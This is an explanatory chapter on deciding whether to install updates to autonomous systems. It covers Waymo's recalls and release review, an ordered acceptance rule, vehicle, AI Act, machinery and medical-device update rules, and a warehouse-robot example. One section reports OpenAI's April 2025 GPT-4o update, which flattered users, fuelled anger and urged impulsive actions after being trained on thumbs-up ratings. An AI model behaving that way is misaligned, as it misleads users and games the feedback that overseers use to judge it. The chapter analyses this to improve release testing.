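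The incidents started again in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) cites the official filing, which states that Waymo updated the software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars entered lanes closed off with cones. California then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company stopped freeway driving across the country. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events.

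On 19 November, Waymo filed a new recall for closed lanes, numbered 26E086. It covers 4,488 vehicles with the fifth or sixth generation of the driving system, while the June recall covered only the fifth. The June software had reached the whole driverless fleet, so the fifth-generation cars in the autumn incidents were running that version or a later one. The June remedy therefore did not end the problem. The filings do not establish that it caused the later incidents. The raw incident counts (13 in the spring and 11 in the autumn) are not enough to tell whether it helped, because the cars may have driven far more freeway miles in one period than in the other.

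Waymo had at least three software versions to choose from, but its cars had entered closed lanes with all of them. Going back to the software from before June would have restored a defect for which the company had already issued a recall. Waymo could still use its current software on city streets, so it barred the cars from freeways. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported on 23 November that the company was still working on a remedy.

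The second recall filed that day was an easier case because Waymo already had a newer version ready, so it needed neither a rollback nor a restriction. One of its cars had been in a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's instructions, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo changed how its cars respond to such directions and completed the update on 6 November, according to Claims Journal.

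Waymo had previously restricted its cars while a fix was still under development. According to an NHTSA (2026) letter about a recall over flooded roads, the company had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by 20 April.

Installing a newer version may also fail to fix a problem that returning to an older one might have avoided. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while its lights were still flashing. According to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the recall covers software from the 20 August 2025 release until the 5 November release. The start date suggests that earlier software lacked this defect, though returning to it could have brought back other faults that Waymo had since fixed. Waymo installed newer software instead. In November 2026, NHTSA opened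 an inquiry into whether that fix had failed, and Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place.

Owners can prepare a restriction in advance, as they would a rollback. They need a quick way to send the new limits to every machine and a safe plan for machines already in the forbidden place, such as a car halfway along a freeway. Waymo could act quickly because it owns all the affected cars. A maker that has sold its robots to hundreds of factories would have to reach each owner, and some robots may be offline.

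## Deciding whether to install, and when an authority must approve

After engineers have compared the versions, run the trials and rehearsed the rollback, their findings may conflict. A candidate version might succeed more often than the active one but need a new permission and be slightly harder to roll back. Somebody has to weigh these findings and decide whether to install the candidate in a particular place of use. In some industries, the law also gives an outside authority a role in that decision.

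### Combining the results

The simplest method is to add the results up. Suppose an owner rates each candidate from 0 to 1 on task success, policy coverage, behaviour and recovery. The owner gives success twice the weight of the others:

score = 0.4 × success + 0.2 × policy coverage + 0.2 × behaviour + 0.2 × recovery

| Candidate | Success | Policy coverage | Behaviour | Recovery | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
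| Version A | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.890 |
| Version B | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.892 |

The owner would choose version B, although no rule covers 40% of its ways of operating. With these weights, a gain of one percentage point in success offsets a loss of two points in coverage. But completing more grasps doesn't make the robot safer when it operates in a way that no rule covers.

Qin and colleagues replace the sum with an ordered list of conditions, and the first one that applies settles the matter:

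1. If the existing software cannot call the candidate correctly, reject it.
2. If the existing rules do not constrain it well enough, reject it, or refer it to a person if approval could resolve the problem.
3. If its behaviour is unacceptable, keep it in the sandbox.
4. If the system could not recover from its failure, keep it in the sandbox or refer it to a person.
5. If its behaviour is acceptable only under certain conditions, or recovery is fragile, limit it to a shadow run.
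6. Otherwise, activate it.

Version B fails the second condition and goes no further, however well it performs. Testing the conditions in this order also saves work, because software can quickly check interfaces and permissions from the manifests, while measuring behaviour takes many runs.

The researchers describe the fifth condition in two ways. Their written procedure sends a candidate with fragile recovery to a shadow run, while their general description lets it take control if operators monitor it closely and keep the rollback ready. An owner could do both in turn. Their experiments did not test the list on its own, because the screening still calculated a combined score.

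A rule like this rejects more good candidates than a weighted score does, because a single unlucky check result is enough to reject one. These rejections usually do little harm, because the old version stays in control while engineers gather more evidence.

The rule's drawbacks are more serious when the old version is dangerous. A candidate must meet fixed limits even if the version it would replace is worse. This could leave a robot running software with a known defect because the repaired version needs a permission that nobody has approved. The owner then has to restrict or stop the robot, or someone with authority has to approve the permission for a limited time.

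### The same candidate in different places

The limits for each check depend on the deployment setting, and Qin and colleagues define three. The table applies them to an invented example in which a new version of a placing skill moves the arm 20% faster, abnormal events rise from 5% to 6% of runs, and engineers have successfully rehearsed the rollback.

| Deployment setting | Rules in Qin and colleagues' scheme | Decision on the faster skill |
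|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Relaxed limits on movement, no human approval | The software activates it automatically |
| Real robot behind a fence | Tighter limits on movement and retries, less tolerance for abnormal events | It takes control, with the old version ready to return |
| Space shared with people | A person approves riskier candidates, and problems go to a person sooner | It waits until someone approves it |

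The person who approves the faster skill for a shared space has to consider the arm's stopping distance, which the success rate does not measure. At 20% more speed, the arm carries 44% more kinetic energy, because energy grows with the square of speed, so with the same braking force it travels 44% farther before it stops. A sensor that used to stop the arm just before it reached a worker's hand may now stop it too late. The approver might ask for a new measurement of the stopping distance, or allow the faster movement only when nobody is nearby.

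Approval should add a person's judgement to the test results, but it should not override a failed test. For example, a person can reasonably decide that a camera module may use the network for a stated purpose, but approving a module that sends distances in millimetres to a program that expects metres does not make it safe.

An approval must also specify the physical setting it covers. If the owner takes down the fence, the approval no longer applies, even though the software hasn't changed.

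### Who decides, and what they write down

Qin and colleagues argue that a person should approve some candidates before they become part of the system, which is a different decision from supervising them afterwards. Their prototype includes only a simple version of this approval and does not model late approvals, several people with different powers, or an organisation's rules.

The developers of a candidate update know it best, but they also want it installed. It makes sense for them to supply the evidence and for someone else to decide, preferably someone responsible for the people the system could harm. In a factory, that might be the manager responsible for safety, and for a coding agent, whoever runs the systems the agent can change. That person cannot study every small update, but can set limits within which software approves updates automatically.

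The record of the decision should let someone who was not involved reconstruct it after an accident. In Qin and colleagues' prototype, the record contains the candidate's origin, the result of every check, the sandbox and shadow measurements, the decision, the later monitoring data, and whether operators kept the version or rolled it back. *UN Regulation No 156* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021) requires makers of road vehicles to keep a similar record of every update, including its purpose, the functions it may affect, whether any of those functions have official approval, whether the maker sought approval for the change, and the conditions for installing it. The maker must also confirm that the update passed its tests.

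Both lists omit the arguments against installing. A useful record would also include who objected and why, which limits the team set before the tests, how many earlier candidates failed, and when the approval expires. Without the objections, an investigator cannot tell whether anyone had warned of a fault.

### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* is an unusually full account of how the company decides whether to deploy. It describes a readiness review that Waymo carries out before safety-relevant software updates, moves into new areas and the introduction of a new vehicle platform. Someone must therefore first judge whether a software update is relevant to safety.

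Favarò and colleagues set out the twelve criteria that the review applies. The table groups them by what they examine.

| Group | Criteria | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Design and engineering | System safety; cybersecurity; verification and validation | Hazard analyses, assessments of possible attacks, and tests tied to written requirements |
| Driving | Collision avoidance; predicted collision risk; impeded progress; rules of the road; vulnerable road users; high-severity situations | Simulated conflicts, predicted rates of collisions and violations, and close study of individual events |
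| Known problems | Conservative severity estimates; risk management | The worst plausible result of each bug, and a list of unresolved risks with deadlines |
| Problems in service | Field safety | Reports from cars on the road, and regular reviews of the monitoring itself |

Several criteria make up for weaknesses in others. A car could avoid collisions by stopping whenever it was unsure, so the criterion on impeded progress counts improper stops, including those near fast roads. Waymo tests collision avoidance in situations where another road user causes the danger, and compares the software's results with those of a modeled human driver who is unimpaired and always watching the hazard. Each group of situations has its own passing score, so good results with other cars cannot offset poor results with cyclists.

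Some criteria concern how the car drives, and others concern whether people have finished necessary work, such as analysing a hazard or resolving a bug. The evidence about driving comes from tests of the candidate release and from earlier releases that behave similarly enough to be relevant. Waymo's confidence in a prediction therefore depends on how much the candidate differs from earlier releases.

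The decision passes through three levels. Each method's owner writes a report on the release. A committee of senior technical and management staff studies all the reports and drafts a recommendation. A Safety Board then makes the decision and is accountable for it. The board also approves the targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to relax a target after a disappointing result.

A separate team maintains the safety case, a structured argument that the whole process works, and another reviewer checks that argument for bias. These reviewers are independent of the people who run the tests, but they work for Waymo.

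The board can partially approve a release, for example by leaving dense fog out of the approved conditions. This is similar to Qin and colleagues' settings, but the two approaches treat a failed check differently. Waymo's board weighs all the criteria together in a qualitative judgement. No criterion formally takes priority, and missing one target does not automatically block a release. Favarò and colleagues argue that nobody can yet add up risks from such different sources in one calculation, and that some criteria are more mature than others. New criteria start as background information and may later become part of the formal review.

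That is a fair argument against a single score, but it does not rule out a few fixed minimums. Qin and colleagues' list has no overall score either. A board that may weigh everything can respond sensibly to a minor shortfall that a fixed rule would penalize. It can also persuade itself to accept a serious one, and outsiders cannot tell which has happened.

They would need the targets to judge, and the paper does not include them. It gives one threshold for high-severity situations only as "X%". Favarò and colleagues write that industry and regulators must first agree on which measures to use, and they refer to other publications for some of Waymo's targets. The paper also contains no worked example of a release that the board approved or refused. Other companies can therefore copy the structure, but not the standard a release must meet. The structure also does not guarantee a good result,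 as Waymo's 2026 recalls over closed freeway lanes showed.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI's measurements favoured an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot, ChatGPT, but some of its experienced testers had a vague feeling that something was wrong. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as trying too hard to please. It flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

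The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it individually. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

Before the release, the model did well on prepared tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and conversation. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk and was researching related problems.

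Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh these subjective impressions against good measurements. It released the update because trial users had responded well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

The user trial was weaker evidence than it appeared. OpenAI assesses such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model to earn the same kind of rating. Users who enjoy flattery may rate it highly, so the trial could make the fault look like an improvement. A larger trial judged the same way would have had the same problem.

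The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. By Sunday, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night, which quickly reduced the problem, and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. The full rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a few days' exposure affected a very large number of conversations.

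In its first account, the company mainly blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It disclosed the testers' doubts only in its second account, a few days later. Neither account includes an estimate of how many people the behaviour harmed.

OpenAI then began adding tests for sycophancy and committed to treating problems such as deception, unreliability and flaws in personality as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence is indirect or qualitative. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some versions earlier, and announce even small updates and their known limitations.

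Qin and colleagues' rule would not have stopped this update, because a rule can act only on what somebody measures, and no check was failing. Letting any tester's unease block a release would be too strict, since a group of testers will nearly always include someone who dislikes a change. A workable compromise is to delay the release until somebody has tried to turn the doubt into a test. In this case, engineers could have given both versions bad plans and angry complaints, then counted how often each version simply agreed.

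### When an outside authority has a say

Whether an owner or maker needs outside permission depends on the product and the country. In Europe, automated vehicles need approval or an operating permit before they enter the market, while in the United States makers certify their own vehicles (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025, *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*). An approval covers a product as it was when the authority examined it, so it may no longer apply after an update.

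UN Regulation 156 sets out when makers of road vehicles need an authority's approval for a software update. It covers cars, buses, lorries, trailers and farm vehicles whose software can change, according to Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156*. A maker must first show an approval authority that it has a sound process for managing updates. For each update, the maker checks whether the approval documents would need new entries, whether the earlier test results still cover the vehicle, and whether any changed function affects the approval. If the update affects an approval, the maker must go back to the authority. Otherwise, it can release the update and keep a record.

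The regulation links software to approvals through an identification number called the RXSWIN, in which the X stands for the number of another UN regulation. For steering, which Regulation 79 covers, the certification company UL describes an identifier that begins with "RX79" and continues with the maker's own number for the software. An inspector can compare the number in the car with the one in the approval. The original regulation allowed makers to declare their software versions to the authority if the vehicle did not store these numbers.

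A new series of amendments updates the provisions on these identification numbers, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025), an entry on a site that tracks vehicle rules. United Nations' *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU n° 156* (2026) reports that the amendments became binding on 4 June 2026 because no participating country objected within six months. According to an interpretation paper listed in the GlobalAutoRegs entry, the new text requires a number for every approval that the maker assesses during an update, unless the maker plans no software updates for that system.

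The EU's AI Act uses a similar idea for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. These systems must go through a conformity assessment, which checks them against the Act's requirements. The provider can often do this assessment itself. A system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider defined in advance and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial modifications. Anyone else who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties.

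The Act originally set these duties to begin in August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems and in August 2027 for those built into regulated products. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Under the same deal, AI in machinery follows the EU's Machinery Regulation, to which the European Commission can add requirements for AI.

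The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and has a narrower definition of substantial modification. A physical change or software update qualifies only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The new hazard or increased risk must also require either new guards or protective devices that alter the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong. Whoever makes such a change professionally takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machine or part.

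The regulation also requires an outside body to assess machines in which a machine-learning system with "self-evolving behaviour" performs a safety function. A model that keeps learning during use clearly fits this description, but it is less clear whether the description covers a model that learns only before installation and stays fixed until the next update. The safety control system must also log each version of the safety software loaded after the sale and keep that record for five years after loading.

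In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration can authorise future changes to a medical device when it authorises the device. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the planned changes, their benefits and risks, and how the maker will develop and test each one. The plan's testing protocol covers the data, the retraining method, the acceptance limits and how updates reach users. If a change falls within the plan and passes its tests, the maker can install it without a new submission. A change outside the plan needs a separate assessment and may need a new authorisation.

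### One retrained model under four sets of rules

Suppose a mobile robot carries boxes through a warehouse in the EU and uses a camera and a vision model to recognise people. The manufacturer retrains the model on more images and sends it to the robot as an update. The robot's sensors, speed and task stay the same.

| Rules | Do they apply to the warehouse robot? | What the retrained model would involve |
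|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 156 | No, it is not a road or farm vehicle | In an approved car, the maker checks whether the approval still covers the software and returns to the authority if it does not |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Yes, for a robot first sold from 20 January 2027 | A new assessment if the change meets the definition of substantial modification, and possibly an outside review if the model performs a safety function |
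| EU AI Act | Through the Machinery Regulation, under the 2026 deal | In a high-risk system that the Act covers directly, a new assessment if the change was unplanned and affects compliance |
| US change control plans | No, the robot is not a medical device | In a powered wheelchair with such a plan, no new submission if the retraining follows it |

For the warehouse robot, the result depends mostly on what stops it when someone steps in front of it. In many designs, a separate laser scanner does this, and the camera model only helps to choose a route. A worse camera model would then cause delays and detours, but the scanner would still stop the robot. If the robot instead relies on the camera model to stop, the model performs a safety function. The manufacturer may then need an outside body to assess the model, and would have to tell that body about later changes that could affect the assessment.

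Whether retraining counts as a substantial modification also depends on who does it. A manufacturer can plan for retraining when it designs the robot, and a change planned this way is not a substantial modification. A warehouse owner who retrains the model without the manufacturer's involvement has no such plan to rely on. If the new model fails to detect people more often and the robot needs an added scanner, the owner may become legally responsible for the robot as its manufacturer.

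Under this definition, a planned update can increase a risk without being a substantial modification, and so can an unplanned update that does not require new protective devices. The manufacturer's general duties and the employer's duty to keep workers safe still apply, but no outside body has to review the update first. A warehouse in the United States is in a similar position with every update, because no federal authority approves warehouse robots' software in advance.

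None of the four sets of update rules covers an ordinary coding agent, even if a mistake could delete a company's records. The AI Act would cover an agent that ranks job applicants, because that use is high-risk under the Act. These laws apply based on a product's type and purpose, so an owner with no legal duty cannot assume that an update is harmless.

### Approving a range of changes in advance

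If an authority must approve each version separately and each review takes three months, a maker that retrains its model every month will either combine its changes into large, infrequent updates, which are harder to test, or leave known faults in place while it waits. If the authority approves the update method in advance, it examines that method only once, and the maker can then correct a fault as soon as the new version passes the agreed tests.

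A plan can also make the tests stricter, because the maker has to commit to the data, measures and limits before it knows how any new version will perform. It cannot drop a measure later because the latest candidate does badly on it. OpenAI had made no such commitment for sycophancy in its trial, so it had to decide after seeing the results how much the testers' doubts should count.

The main objection is that a plan defines the permitted changes by measurements, and a learned model can change in ways those measurements do not capture. Suppose the plan lets the manufacturer retrain the warehouse robot's camera model as long as it detects the person in at least 989 of 1,000 test images, and 20 of the images show the person crouching to pick something up. A retrained model could miss 11 of those 20 people and still meet the requirement.

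| Model | Standing people detected | Crouching people detected | All people detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 99.0% | 98% | 99.0% |
| Retrained | 99.5% | 85% | 99.2% |

The retrained model passes with a better overall result, although it misses crouching people more than seven times as often. It misses an average of eight people in the whole test, down from ten, and only about three of those eight are crouching, so someone reading the total would see no reason to look further. The plan as written allows this change, but the authority would probably not have agreed to it.

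A better plan would set a separate limit for crouching people and include enough images of them to detect a decline. This works only for groups that someone thought to list. Retraining can also affect results for people carrying ladders, people behind plastic sheeting, or a combination nobody has imagined. The proposal to keep one certificate for a robot while its skills change has the same weakness.

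Supporters of advance approval can reply, often correctly, that a full review of each version would use much the same tests and miss the same groups. But a reviewer who looks at each new version might notice something odd, and an automatic pass removes that chance. A reasonable plan would therefore let the maker release small changes without further approval, but require a person to examine the cases where the old and new versions disagree. It would also compare every version with the one the authority originally examined, so that small losses do not accumulate.

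The worse the consequences of an unnoticed change, the narrower the range of changes an authority should allow. It can allow a lot of retraining if a separate scanner stops the robot, but much less if the robot relies on the camera model alone to stop.
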